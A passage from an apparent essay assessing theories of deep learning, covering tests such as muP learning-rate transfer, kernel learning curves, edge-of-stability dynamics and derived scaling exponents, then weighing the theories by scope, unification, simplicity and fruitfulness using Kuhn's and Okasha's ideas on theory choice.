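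The theory that gains support describes signals in random networks at the start of training. Researchers also call it mean-field theory, but it differs from the theory of moving neurons described earlier. It mainly predicts whether a network can train at all. Depth alone did not improve generalization. A 50-layer network that kept the full image resolution reached 89.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, well above the 10,000-layer network.

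### Learning rates that transfer across width

Under muP, features and outputs change equally fast at every width, so the best learning rate should stabilize as a network widens. *Tensor Programs V* tested whether researchers could therefore tune a small network and reuse its settings on a large one. The scaling exponents came from the derivation, not from fitting the large networks.

The prediction could easily have failed. In the standard parameterization, the best learning rate for a plain network on CIFAR-10 shifted by about a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192, and copying settings from small translation and language models to larger ones made training diverge. With muP, the best learning rate at width 128 was still the best at width 8,192.

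The largest test used a version of the language model GPT-3. The researchers tuned a model with 40 million parameters and copied the settings to one with 6.7 billion. Tuning took 7% of the computation needed to train the large model. The large model's validation loss was 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a model retrained with the original GPT-3 settings. The researchers acknowledged that the comparison was flawed, because the retrained model used a different method of encoding word positions by mistake and ran at lower numerical precision. So the test shows that the copied settings worked, but not how much of the improvement came from muP.

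A smaller, cleaner test on translation compared two ways of choosing settings for a 40-million-parameter model, using the same computing budget for tuning. The researchers either copied the settings from a 4-million-parameter model or tuned the larger model directly. Across 25 repeats of the whole search for each method, the median score was 35.33 with copied settings and 35.00 with direct tuning. Some settings did not transfer, including those that control regularization, and the best initial scale of the weights transferred poorly between networks of different depth.

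The successful prediction supports Yang and Hu's classification of infinite-width limits, especially the feature-learning part. It gives less support to mean-field theory as an account of generalization, because *Tensor Programs V* dealt mainly with training loss.

### Why the prediction succeeded

A correct prediction supports a theory only to the extent that the result occurred for the reasons the theory gives. Transferring a learning rate from a narrow network to a wider one is useful only if the best learning rate stops changing at a width where the loss is still improving. The derivation of muP does not explain why this happens, and *Tensor Programs V* left it as a puzzle.

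Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, gave a condition for when transfer beats direct tuning. Suppose that at width n the loss is about n^(−α) above its infinite-width value and the best learning rate is about n^(−β) from its own limit. Loss is roughly quadratic near the best learning rate, so using the small network's rate in a very wide one raises the wide network's loss by about n^(−2β). The condition is that β is larger than α/2. With α = 1 and β = ½, making the small network ten times as wide divides both the loss gap and the added loss by 10, so transfer has no asymptotic advantage. With β = 1, it divides the added loss by 100.

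muP does not guarantee that β is large enough. On an artificial task, Ghosh and colleagues found that the learning rate which was best for two-layer networks up to a width of 8,192 was clearly wrong for wider ones. They suggest that transfer works in practice because a few directions in parameter space account for most of the fall in the loss. These directions behave alike at all widths and set the best learning rate, while the many other directions bring the benefit of extra width. Their measurements on language models trained with Adam fit this explanation, but it is still a hypothesis.

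Three years after the successful experiments, *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) gave the first proof that the best learning rate converges as network width n grows. The proof holds for deep linear networks at any fixed number of training steps. After one step, the best learning rate's distance from its limit shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

Other researchers doubt that the assumptions of muP hold long enough to explain its success. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, examined the assumption that weight updates stay strongly aligned with a layer's inputs. If this assumption holds, a network four times as wide needs updates half as large relative to its weights. In their language models, the assumption failed soon after training began. From then on, the updates needed to be the same relative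 size at both widths.

In the long run, the relative size of an update depends on the learning rate times the weight decay. One form of weight decay keeps this product constant, for example by multiplying the weight decay by four when the learning rate is divided by four. The relative size then stays the same, which overrides the scaling that muP prescribes. Learning rates transferred better with this form than with the one that followed muP throughout. Kosson and colleagues conclude that muP mostly acts as a gentler start to training, and that a stronger warm-up (a gradual rise in the learning rate) can largely replace it.

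*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) identified four differences between muP and the standard parameterization for transformers and tested all 16 combinations. Almost all of muP's advantage came from a higher learning rate in the embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers. The other three differences contributed little, but the result partly vindicates the original reasoning, because *Tensor Programs V* had already warned that lowering the learning rate for the whole network would leave the word embeddings of wide models almost untrained.

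The length of training also limits transfer, because the derivation keeps the number of steps fixed as the width grows. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) finds that the best peak learning rate falls with the cube root of training length, so a run eight times as long needs half the rate. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) studies width and training length growing together, which is harder because the loss in the limit keeps changing. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) questions how well transfer under muP works in very large training runs. The 2022 prediction was risky and largely correct, but these results weaken it as evidence for its assumptions.

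### Learning curves for kernel regression

Kernel theory gives the final predictions for any particular training set. Deriving the average test error for a given number of examples takes further work. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) derives this average for any kernel and any data. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) gives a simpler derivation.

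A kernel divides the target function into independent patterns, each with a strength λᵢ. With n examples and no regularization, kernel regression learns a share Lᵢ of pattern i:

Lᵢ = λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ), with κ chosen so that the shares add up to n

The examples act as a budget, and strong patterns take the largest shares. If the labels contain no noise, the expected squared error is

error = n / (n − Σ Lᵢ²) × Σ (1 − Lᵢ)² vᵢ²

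where vᵢ is the amount of pattern i in the target.

Suppose a kernel has 10 patterns of strength 1 and 1,000 patterns of strength 0.01. With 100 training examples (n = 100), κ is 0.1, so the kernel learns 91% of each strong pattern and 9% of each weak one. Added up over all the patterns, these shares equal 100, the number of examples. For a target with a total squared size of 1 that consists only of strong patterns, the expected error is 0.01, so the kernel almost solves the task. The expected error rises to 0.99 if a target of the same size consists only of weak patterns, which means the kernel learns almost nothing about it.

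Nothing in the formula is fitted to the measured errors. The kernel and the data determine the strengths, and the target determines the vᵢ. But we therefore need to know the whole target function, including the labels of the test examples, so Simon, Dickens and colleagues call such an estimate "omniscient". We can use it to test the theory but not to forecast the error on a task whose labels are unknown.

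Canatar and colleagues calculated learning curves for the neural tangent kernel of a two-layer network on two tasks, telling 0s from 1s and telling 8s from 9s. Their formula correctly implied that error would fall faster on the 0s and 1s, and the predicted curves closely matched averages over 50 trials. The formula worked equally well for another kernel on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. When the researchers added noise to the labels, the error rose to a peak and then fell as the training set grew, as predicted. For artificial inputs with 100 dimensions, the theory predicted possible peaks near 100 and roughly 5,000 examples, and the experimental results matched.

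A wrong formula would be very unlikely to match whole curves for several datasets and kernels. The success is more impressive because the formula was derived with non-rigorous methods from statistical physics. The derivation also formally applies to infinitely many examples, yet the formula was accurate even for small training sets.

This directly supports the kernel limit's predictions about generalization. The formula also predicted the error of a real network with 50,000 hidden neurons, until the training set became so large that the network's finite width mattered. These results confirm kernel theory where its conditions hold, but experiments comparing networks with their own kernels suggest that many ordinary networks do not meet those conditions.

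### Training at the edge of stability

Gradient descent should become unstable when the sharpness (here the largest curvature) exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate η. Along a direction with curvature h, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. For η = 0.1, the limit is 20. With a curvature of 19, the factor is −0.9, so the parameters jump from side to side while getting closer to the minimum. With a curvature of 21, the factor is −1.1, and the jumps grow.

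In 2021, Cohen and colleagues reported that when networks are trained with full-batch gradient descent, the sharpness rises to about 2/η and then hovers there, while the loss fluctuates but continues to fall over longer periods. They called this the edge of stability. Reproducing this result with a later theory counts as accommodation rather than prediction, because the result was already known.

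Cohen, Damian and colleagues went further in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2025). They derived an equation for the smoothed path of the parameters, with the rapid oscillations averaged out. Suppose the parameters oscillate along the sharpest direction with an average squared size of σ². The first-order effects of the oscillation cancel, but a second-order effect remains, which pushes the parameters toward lower sharpness S:

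dθ/dt = −η (∇L + ½σ²∇S)

The theory gives the value of σ² in the equation. For the sharpness to stay at 2/η, the two terms must balance along ∇S, so σ² = −2(∇S · ∇L)/‖∇S‖². This value can be calculated without first measuring the oscillations or fitting a constant to the path.

The equation accurately predicted the smoothed path of actual training runs over long periods, for several kinds of network. It also predicted the size of the oscillations. A wrong equation could easily have reproduced the hovering, since the derivation builds that in. It would have been much less likely to match the whole path of the parameters, because small errors add up during training.

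This is a success for a special model of full-batch optimization, which does not cover the noise in SGD. It supports implicit bias accounts to the extent that it shows how a learning rate steers training away from sharp regions. But the equation only describes where training goes, and does not imply that less sharp solutions generalize better.

The stability limit does not carry over to every optimizer. With momentum μ, the limit becomes (2 + 2μ)/η, or 3.8/η for μ = 0.9. For adaptive optimizers such as Adam, it applies to the curvature after the optimizer has rescaled the parameters. Čović and colleagues tested this version on Muon with a small network of five hidden layers. The rescaled sharpness went well above the limit, but training did not diverge. They suspect that Muon's steps are poorly aligned with the sharpest directions, and leave its true stability limit an open question.

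### The images that diffusion models produce

A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. In theory, a model that learned to remove noise perfectly from its training images could only reproduce those images, but real diffusion models produce new ones.

Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An Analytic Theory of Creativity in Convolutional Diffusion Models*, explained this by two limits of convolutional networks. Each output pixel depends only on a local window of the input, and the network applies the same computation at every position. They derived the best possible noise remover under these limits. It compares each noisy patch with patches from the training images and moves it toward the best matches. Different parts of the image can follow different training images, so the result is a mosaic. Two training images divided into four regions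 that combine freely would give 2⁴ = 16 mosaics, 14 of them new.

The formula predicts a specific image for each sample of starting noise, without training a network. Kamb and Ganguli compared these predictions with the images that trained convolutional networks produced from the same noise. The predictions typically accounted for more than 90% of the variation in pixel values. For networks that also used attention, which combines information from distant parts of the image, they accounted for about three quarters.

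Kamb and Ganguli did not fix the size of the local window beforehand. It changes as the noise decreases, and they calibrated it using trained networks. The test was still severe, because a color image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values, and a few window sizes could not have produced a match across many different images by accident.

None of the five theories made this prediction. It comes from the architecture and the training images, whereas most implicit bias accounts concern the optimizer. It still supports the broader idea that a network can generalize because something prevents it from reaching the solution that best fits its training data.

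### Scaling exponents from the statistics of language

The test loss of language models falls roughly as a power of the amount of training text. The exponent decides how much an additional trillion tokens is worth, but researchers have usually found it by training models and fitting a curve. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculated it from two measurements of the text:

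1. The correlation between two tokens falls with the distance n between them, as n^(−β).
2. The uncertainty about the next token falls toward a limit as the model sees more of the preceding text. With n tokens of context, the remaining excess is about n^(−γ).

A sample of P tokens measures correlations with a random error of about 1/√P. A model can therefore only detect correlations up to the distance at which n^(−β) equals 1/√P, which is P^(1/(2β)). If it quickly learns to use all the context within that distance, its excess loss is the uncertainty that remains there:

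excess loss ≈ P^(−γ/(2β))

The researchers tested this with transformers trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of short AI-written children's stories, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Dataset | γ | β | Predicted exponent | Text needed to halve the excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 42 times as much |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 136 times as much |

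The measured learning curves agreed with both exponents within the margins of error over most of the range tested. The theory also implied that loss curves for different context lengths would fall onto a single curve after rescaling with the same γ and β, and they did.

A power law in the loss would be weak evidence on its own for a theory that predicted it, because one can arise without any power laws in the data. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small transformers to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points with randomly placed links. Neither the links nor the walks contained any power laws. The loss still fell as a power of the amount of data, with an average exponent of 0.75, and a power law fitted the results far better than an exponential curve did.

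This does not refute the account by Cagnetta and colleagues, because language models may face a different bottleneck. In a random walk, the next point depends only on the current one, so a model gains nothing from looking further back. It has to learn a large table of probabilities, and simple counting would reduce the excess loss in proportion to 1/P. But the result does mean that only the numerical exponents can give the theory much support. If all exponents between 0.05 and 0.5 had been equally plausible, a wrong theory would have had about a 6% chance of coming within 0.013 of the right value for TinyStories.

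The claim that the theory has no free parameters also needs qualification. Cagnetta and colleagues fitted no constant to the learning curve, but they estimated γ from the losses of trained language models, because counting long sequences directly would take too much text. Different kinds of model gave similar values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. For WikiText, they estimated β only from distances up to about 32 tokens, where the correlations followed a simple power law. With one architecture on TinyStories, the rescaled curves matched best for a β between 0.6 and 0.7. A β of 0.65 would give an exponent of 0.25 instead of 0.185, although that model's learning curve still fitted the original prediction.

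Barkeshli and colleagues warn that leaving out the limit that the loss approaches when fitting a curve can make an exponent look less than half as large as it is. Cagnetta and colleagues rescaled their curves without subtracting a limit, so their exponents may describe the range they measured better than the final approach to the limit. That range covers contexts of a few tens of tokens, far shorter than those of current commercial models.

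The successful prediction again came from a special model, this time a model of language. Its success does not support the kernel limit, since Cagnetta and colleagues expect methods with fixed features to learn more slowly than the formula implies. Compression accounts also emphasize regularities in the data, but nobody derived the exponent from them.

### Phase transitions in singular learning theory

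Singular learning theory implies that a Bayesian learner moves from simpler to more accurate solutions as data accumulate. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen and colleagues tested this on a small network that compresses six input features into two hidden neurons and then reconstructs them. They derived an exact formula for the loss and found that certain solutions form regular polygons, with each corner representing one feature.

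The polygons differ in loss and learning coefficient, so the free energy formula predicts an order in which they should dominate the posterior. Sampling confirmed that the posterior moved to polygons with lower losses and higher coefficients as the number of examples grew. SGD also paused near some of the same solutions, and the estimated coefficient tended to rise as the loss fell.

The Bayesian result is a success for singular learning theory, although Chen and colleagues had to estimate some of the coefficients by sampling. The SGD result is weaker evidence because almost any theory predicts that training will reach lower losses over time, and the exact solutions for deep linear networks also predict that networks learn simple structure first.

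Later tests have had mixed results. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* used the estimated coefficient to divide the training of small transformers into stages, which coincided with changes in the models' behavior and internal structure. It did not derive the timing of these changes beforehand, and in one stage the estimate fell even though the loss was still improving. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* tested whether the rate of such transitions depends exponentially on a free energy barrier, as the rate of a chemical reaction does on an energy barrier. It also measured how the coefficient changes with task difficulty. Some results matched the theory and others deviated from it. The wide margin of error in *Measuring Dead Directions* suggests that in 2026 estimates for whole networks were still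 too uncertain for precise predictions.

Hoogland argued in *The shallow reality of 'deep learning theory'* (2023) that singular learning theory was the most promising route to a theory of deep learning. Ege Erdil replied in the comments that deep learning theories had so far mostly rationalized known facts, and asked for concrete "out-of-sample predictions". Another commenter thought singular learning theory was further from predicting properties of real networks than the neural tangent kernel was.

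The polygon experiment partly answers Erdil, but only for a toy model. No later test involved calculating, before training, when an ordinary network would change from one solution to another. The information bottleneck account made a comparably risky prediction by linking generalization to a compression phase, and that prediction failed.

Researchers could use the crossover formula to make a risky prediction from singular learning theory. They could estimate the losses and learning coefficients of two competing solutions, calculate the number of examples at which the posterior should switch between them, and publish that number before running the experiment. They would also need to bound the formula's remainder beforehand.

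## Comparing scope, unification, simplicity and fruitfulness

We can't rank the five general theories by their predictive record alone. Scope, unification, simplicity and fruitfulness can help, but only if we turn each into questions with definite answers. The question "Is this theory simple?", for example, can have three different answers for the same theory.

### Scope

We can judge a theory's scope by which architectures, amounts of data and optimizers it covers, and by which measurable quantities it determines. A theory can do well on one of these and badly on another.

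The minimum description length account covers the most models, because its error bound holds for any architecture and any training method. But it provides only this bound, which is often too loose to be useful. The width limits cover only very wide networks, but they predict the outputs at every step of training, and mean-field theory also predicts the features.

Yang and Hu's method for deriving width limits applies to almost any architecture, including transformers. *Tensor Programs IVb* extended it to optimizers such as Adam. When features stay fixed under these optimizers, the outputs follow a nonlinear version of the kernel equation, so kernel theory's simple formula for the final predictions no longer applies.

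In both width limits, theorists usually keep the dataset fixed while the width goes to infinity. Simon and colleagues point out that a network with unlimited parameters can fit any fixed dataset perfectly, so these limits do not capture how the loss of real models depends on their size. A theory that does would probably have to let the model and the dataset grow together. Singular learning theory has the opposite problem, because only the data grow in its limit. It also covers ordinary optimizers only under an added assumption. Implicit bias theorems cover many optimizers, but mostly for linear networks or other special classes.

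### Unification

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes the philosopher Philip Kitcher's view of unification, in which scientists reuse the same patterns of reasoning to derive many phenomena and so have fewer facts to accept without explanation. The opposite is a patchwork of separate models, in which the success of one does not support the others.

One way to test whether a theory unifies its results is to consider what would follow if an experiment refuted one of them. The refutation would cast doubt on the others if they all follow from one assumption, but not if they only share a vocabulary.

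The width limits pass this test. Yang and Hu wrote all of training as a sequence of matrix multiplications and functions applied to each neuron separately. A single theorem gives the distribution of the neurons' values after every step, in the limit of infinite width. Different scaling exponents lead to the kernel limit or the mean-field limit, so a mistake in the theorem would cast doubt on both. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, derived the same feature-learning limit using methods from statistical physics. In their equations, a number γ₀ sets the strength of feature learning. Setting γ₀ to 0 gives the kernel limit, and setting it to 1 gives the muP limit.

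Implicit bias accounts are less unified. Razin and Cohen showed that norms cannot explain matrix completion, but this did not affect the maximum-margin theorem, because the two subjects share the name "implicit bias" but no premise. The margin results are more unified with one another, because in the idealized linear case the norm that defines an optimizer's steps also defines the margin it maximizes. Compression accounts also share mainly a name, so the information bottleneck's failure did not affect the description length bound.

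*A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) argues that every unification widens a model's scope, reduces its assumptions, or does both. If so, scoring scope, simplicity and unification separately may count the same merit twice.

### Simplicity

A theory can be simple because it makes few assumptions, has few adjustable quantities or is easy to calculate with. The kernel limit is the easiest to calculate with. With 100 training examples, its final predictions depend on a table of 100 × 100 = 10,000 kernel values. In the feature-learning limit, the calculation has to relate every example at every training step to every other example at every other step. For 100 examples and 100 steps, that takes tables with 100 million entries for each layer.

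Calculating the feature-learning limit exactly takes exponentially long, so Bordelon and Pehlevan approximate it by repeated random sampling. According to *Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks* (2023), the computation this requires grows with the cube of the number of training steps, so predicting a run ten times as long takes a thousand times as much computation.

The kernel and feature-learning limits hardly differ in their assumptions, since Yang and Hu derive both from the same mild conditions on the activation and the loss. The kernel limit has one fewer adjustable quantity because it fixes γ₀ at 0, but this also removes feature learning. Bordelon and Pehlevan found that a fixed kernel, even with first-order corrections, could fail where their full solution remained accurate. The kernel limit's simplicity is a good reason to calculate with it, but not evidence that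 features stay fixed in real networks.

The other theories are also simple in some ways and complicated in others. For example, singular learning theory describes complexity with only two numbers, but they are very hard to calculate. An implicit bias claim can be stated briefly, but it becomes longer when one adds the conditions that make it true.

### Fruitfulness

A fruitful theory can lead to new methods, measurements or questions. Mean-field theory has the best record for methods because of muP, which researchers continue to extend. *Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks* adapts it to changes in depth, and *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) applies it to a recurrent alternative to the standard transformer. Kernel theory led to methods for data attribution, which trace a model's output to particular training examples. Singular learning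 theory contributed a measurement, the local learning coefficient. The information bottleneck mostly led to questions, and the answers were evidence against it.

Fruitfulness is weak evidence of truth. Jeffares and van der Schaar describe how work on grokking uncovered a numerical instability in the softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities, and led to a more stable replacement. That replacement would still work if every theory of grokking were wrong. They also discuss the lottery ticket hypothesis, according to which a large untrained network contains a much smaller one that could be trained alone to match the full network's accuracy. Finding these small networks before training is still impractical, but the idea that a few weights matter most influenced later methods for compressing and fine-tuning models.

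### LawrenceC's change of mind

In April 2026 a researcher who writes as LawrenceC reviewed Simon and colleagues' paper in *Quick Paper Review*. LawrenceC argued that this kind of theory had mostly explained known results and had yielded little of practical use. LawrenceC considered muP an exception, but one that researchers could also have found by experiment or with toy models. In the comments, LawrenceC added that toy models of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, had arguably been more productive than all of deep learning theory, and that at least one leading AI company was using techniques derived from them.

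Vaintrob defended theory in the comments on another of LawrenceC's posts, *The paper that killed deep learning theory*. He compared the field to physics before the Second World War, when researchers had useful limits and toy examples, such as the hydrogen atom, but could explain only a little of what happens in the sun. He argued that a theory explains only a tiny fraction of the observations until enough of its parts are in place. LawrenceC replied that the physicists of the 1930s already knew what the sun was made of, roughly where its energy came from and what it might turn into, whereas deep learning theory had regularities such as scaling laws but only a rudimentary account of the mechanism. He therefore wanted proponents of any ambitious new theory to name a clear insight that older learning theory had lacked, or else to overcome skepticism with interesting experimental results.

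A few days after the review, LawrenceC partly retracted it in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. LawrenceC had thought of muP as the work of one brilliant person, Greg Yang. But earlier mean-field research on how signals travel through random networks, which also led to the 10,000-layer networks, already contained special cases of Yang's main theorem. LawrenceC now credited this research with cumulative progress and with falsifiable predictions that had succeeded in practice.

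LawrenceC already knew that muP worked and, without any new experiment, changed their view of where it came from. Its origin matters for fruitfulness because a tradition in which each result builds on the last is more likely to produce further results than an isolated success is. But LawrenceC still held that none of this work addresses the puzzle raised by the random-label experiment. The retraction therefore improves mean-field theory's score for fruitfulness without making the theory a better explanation of generalization.

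### Whether muP needed the theory

Yang himself supports the claim that simple arguments are enough to derive muP. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, call the original derivation "fairly involved" and replace it with elementary linear algebra.

Their argument uses the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. If the n values in a layer are of order one, the vector of those values has a length of about √n. To keep both the values and their changes at order one in the next layer, the weight matrix and each update to it need a spectral norm of about

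√(number of outputs / number of inputs)

For a hidden layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, the condition requires a spectral norm of 1. A random matrix with that norm has entries of about 0.005. An update from a single example can have the same norm with entries of about 0.0001, because their effects on that example's input add up. The features can therefore change substantially even though each weight changes by only about a fiftieth of its size. The same condition applies to SGD and Adam.

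This derivation assumes that the different contributions to a feature's change do not cancel. Other simple derivations assume more. *Local Loss Optimization in the Infinite Width* (2024), which adapts muP to two alternatives to ordinary gradient computation, considers a single training step in a linear network and acknowledges that extending the result to longer training would require Yang's full method.

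The short derivation also starts from the requirement that features change by order one at every width. Researchers had a reason to impose this requirement because they had seen in the kernel limit what happens without it. So the short derivation, found in 2023, does not show that anyone would have looked for the rule without the theory. But it does mean that the rule's success cannot support the parts of the theory that only the longer derivation needs.

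*Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) found experimentally that other parameterizations could also transfer learning rates across widths if each used suitable exponents. When a network became ten times as wide, the best base learning rate fell by about 11% in the standard parameterization and 13% in muP. The exponents also came from theoretical arguments, so the result counts against muP's uniqueness more than against the value of theory.

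*How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* is a more direct challenge, because it compares muP with a formula fitted to experiments. The researchers trained models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters and obtained

learning rate = 38.46 × N^(−0.22) × D^(−0.35)

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Ten times as many parameters call for a learning rate 40% lower, and ten times as much data for one 55% lower. They then trained models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens each. On tests of general knowledge in English and Chinese, the models that used the fitted formula clearly did better than those that used muP. The comparison does not isolate the original theory, because the muP runs also relied on later rules for depth, weight decay and training length. The formula, for its part, has three fitted constants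 and may need refitting for a different kind of model.

Theory led researchers to muP, so it deserves credit for fruitfulness. But they could have found muP another way, and for some large models a fitted curve now works better.

### Seven desiderata and whom they favor

Simon and colleagues propose their own list of standards, drawn from the history of mechanics in physics. Most of these standards correspond to values already discussed.

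| Desideratum | What it requires | Closest value |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental | The theory starts from the basic equations of training and eventually derives its other assumptions | Unification |
| Mathematical | It makes unambiguous quantitative statements | None, but it makes accuracy easier to test |
| Predictive | Simple, repeatable measurements support its claims | Accuracy |
| Comprehensive | One picture covers training, hidden representations and final weights | Scope |
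| Intuitive | It offers simple insight instead of technical complexity | Simplicity |
| Useful | It reduces tuning, guides the design of datasets and supports AI safety | Fruitfulness, although Kuhn meant new phenomena more than applications |
| Humble | It is explicit about where it breaks down | None, but it keeps claims about scope honest |

Simon and colleagues present these as goals for their program, a "mechanics" of learning. If used to judge rival theories, the list would favor that program. Singular learning theory starts from a Bayesian posterior and the description length account from a finished model, so both would fail the first requirement even if their predictions were accurate. The entry for comprehensiveness also leaves out performance on new data, although the paper's opening definition of a theory includes it. A statistician would probably have put generalization first.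 The blogger behind *thoughts on learning mechanics*, whose research belongs to the program, admits that its framing "seems tailored to flatter my biases".

The program does not yet meet several of the standards on its own list, which suggests the list is not rigged. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that they have no unified framework for networks that are nonlinear in both their inputs and their parameters, and LawrenceC found the practical applications weak. A fairer version of the first requirement would accept any starting assumptions, as long as they are explicit and the theory's results are derived from them.

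### Scores for the five theories

The scores below rate each theory as an account of the networks people actually train. They exclude the theory's predictive record and don't indicate how much weight each value should get.

| Theory | Scope | Unification | Simplicity | Fruitfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel limit | Medium: gives outputs and test error for many architectures, but only with fixed features | High: one equation yields training speed, final predictions and learning curves | High: has an explicit formula, at the price of leaving out feature learning | Medium: led to data attribution methods and the distinction between lazy and rich training |
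| Mean-field theory | Medium: covers features and many optimizers, but does not by itself explain test performance | High: belongs to one family with the kernel limit, and one theorem yields both | Medium: needs few assumptions, but its predictions are very costly to calculate | High: led to muP and its extensions to depth and new architectures |
| Singular learning theory | Medium: covers many kinds of model, but only for Bayesian learners with enough data | Medium: one formula yields the complexity penalty and the expected loss, but its link to SGD is a conjecture | Medium: uses two numbers that are very hard to calculate | Medium: added a new measurement of training, but few practical methods |
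| Implicit bias | Medium: covers many optimizers, but mostly in special classes of network | Low: relies on separate theorems for margins, rank and curvature | Low: its claims depend on the schedule, batch size and constants | Medium: led to a successful equation for full-batch training and new questions about optimizers |
| Compression | Medium: the description length bound covers any model but limits only its error | Low: one word covers three claims that can fail separately | Medium: the bound has a short proof, but the choice of code is open | Medium: made code length a useful measurement, while the bottleneck mostly prompted refutations |

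## Combining the criteria into a verdict

By the scores above, the kernel limit is simpler than mean-field theory but less fruitful. Which theory is better overall depends on how much weight each value gets, and a list of values does not include those weights.

### Why shared criteria leave the choice open

Kuhn argued in 1977 that scientists can agree on what makes a good theory and still reasonably choose different theories. One reason is that each criterion is imprecise. Copernicus's sun-centered astronomy was simpler in that it needed one circle per planet to explain the rough pattern of the motions, where Ptolemy's earth-centered system needed two. But it did not make a planet's position easier to calculate. The criteria also conflict. Although Copernicus's system used fewer circles, Ptolemy's was more consistent with the physics of the time, which relied on a stationary earth to explain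 how stones fall and water pumps work.

Even when judged by accuracy alone, each of two rival theories can do better on different facts. The oxygen theory of burning accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, while the phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. Chemists had to decide which facts mattered more. McMullin, in *Rationality and Paradigm Change in Science*, suggests that Priestley, who defended phlogiston, and Lavoisier, who defended oxygen, used similar criteria but perhaps weighted them differently. Researchers comparing the two width limits have a similar choice, since kernel theory gives whole learning curves for test error and mean-field theory describes how features move.

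Kuhn concluded that the criteria work as values, which influence a choice, rather than as rules, which determine it. Norton (2012), in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, objects to the word "values" because people choose values freely and hold them for their own sake. One society may prize free speech and another obedience without either making a factual mistake. Criteria for theories, he argues, are means of getting closer to the truth, and the world determines which ones work. An inconsistent theory, for instance, must contain at least one false statement, whatever anyone prefers. Course notes from the University of Pittsburgh (2011), where Norton works, add that Kuhn's account would fit a cult equally well, because cult members can also share stable values and argue about how to apply them.

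Kuhn said that he could not explain why science succeeds without solving the problem of induction, the problem of what justifies inferences from past observations. Norton replies that we don't need to solve it to show that a criterion leads toward the truth in a particular field. I think Norton is right, and his view helps us decide how much weight to give each criterion. He counts simplicity only as a stand-in for background facts, so the kernel limit's simplicity gives us no reason to favor it for networks whose features change.

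### Arrow's theorem for theories

Kuhn thought that many ways of weighing the criteria were acceptable. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, raised the more worrying possibility that none is. The argument uses a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Okasha treats each criterion as a voter who ranks the theories, and asks for a rule that turns these rankings into one overall ranking. The rule should meet four conditions:

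- **Unrestricted domain:** it gives an overall ranking whatever the separate rankings are.
- **Weak Pareto:** if one theory is better than another by every criterion, it ranks higher overall.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the overall order of two theories depends only on how each criterion orders those two, not on where a third theory stands.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single criterion gets its way on every pair of theories, regardless of the others.

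With two theories, a majority of the criteria can decide. With three or more, Arrow's theorem implies that no rule meets all four conditions.

Three invented rankings show how majority voting breaks down:

| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of calculation | Kernel | Mean-field | Singular |
| Fit to trained networks | Mean-field | Singular | Kernel |
| Generality | Singular | Kernel | Mean-field |

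Kernel theory beats mean-field theory on ease and generality. Mean-field theory beats singular learning theory on ease and fit. Singular learning theory beats kernel theory on fit and generality. Each theory beats one rival and loses to the other by two criteria to one, so there is no overall ranking. If we instead compare two theories first and then compare the winner with the third, the order decides the verdict. Singular learning theory wins if we start with kernel and mean-field theory, but kernel theory wins if we start with mean-field and singular learning theory.

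Awarding points for rank avoids the circle but violates independence. With two points for first place on a criterion and one for second, all three theories score 3. If singular learning theory then drops from second to last for fit, kernel theory takes second place and its score rises to 4. This puts it ahead of mean-field theory, although the order of those two is unchanged on every criterion.

We could also make fit to the data the dictator and use the other criteria only to break ties. Okasha objects that this rule would favor theories that overfit. It would also have favored the absurd theory about prime-valued weights.

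### Scores instead of rankings

A ranking leaves out how far apart the theories are. The economist Amartya Sen showed that voting rules can avoid Arrow's result if they use numerical scores that are comparable between people. Okasha applies the same idea to theories. The invented scores below give the same three rankings as before.

| Theory | Ease | Fit | Generality | Total | Total, fit doubled | Total, generality doubled |
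|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | 9 | 3 | 4 | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| Mean-field | 4 | 8 | 2 | 14 | 22 | 16 |
| Singular | 2 | 5 | 8 | 15 | 20 | 23 |

Each of the three totals gives a proper ranking, but each theory comes first in one of them. To use the totals, we have to know whether a point of fit is worth as much as a point of ease.

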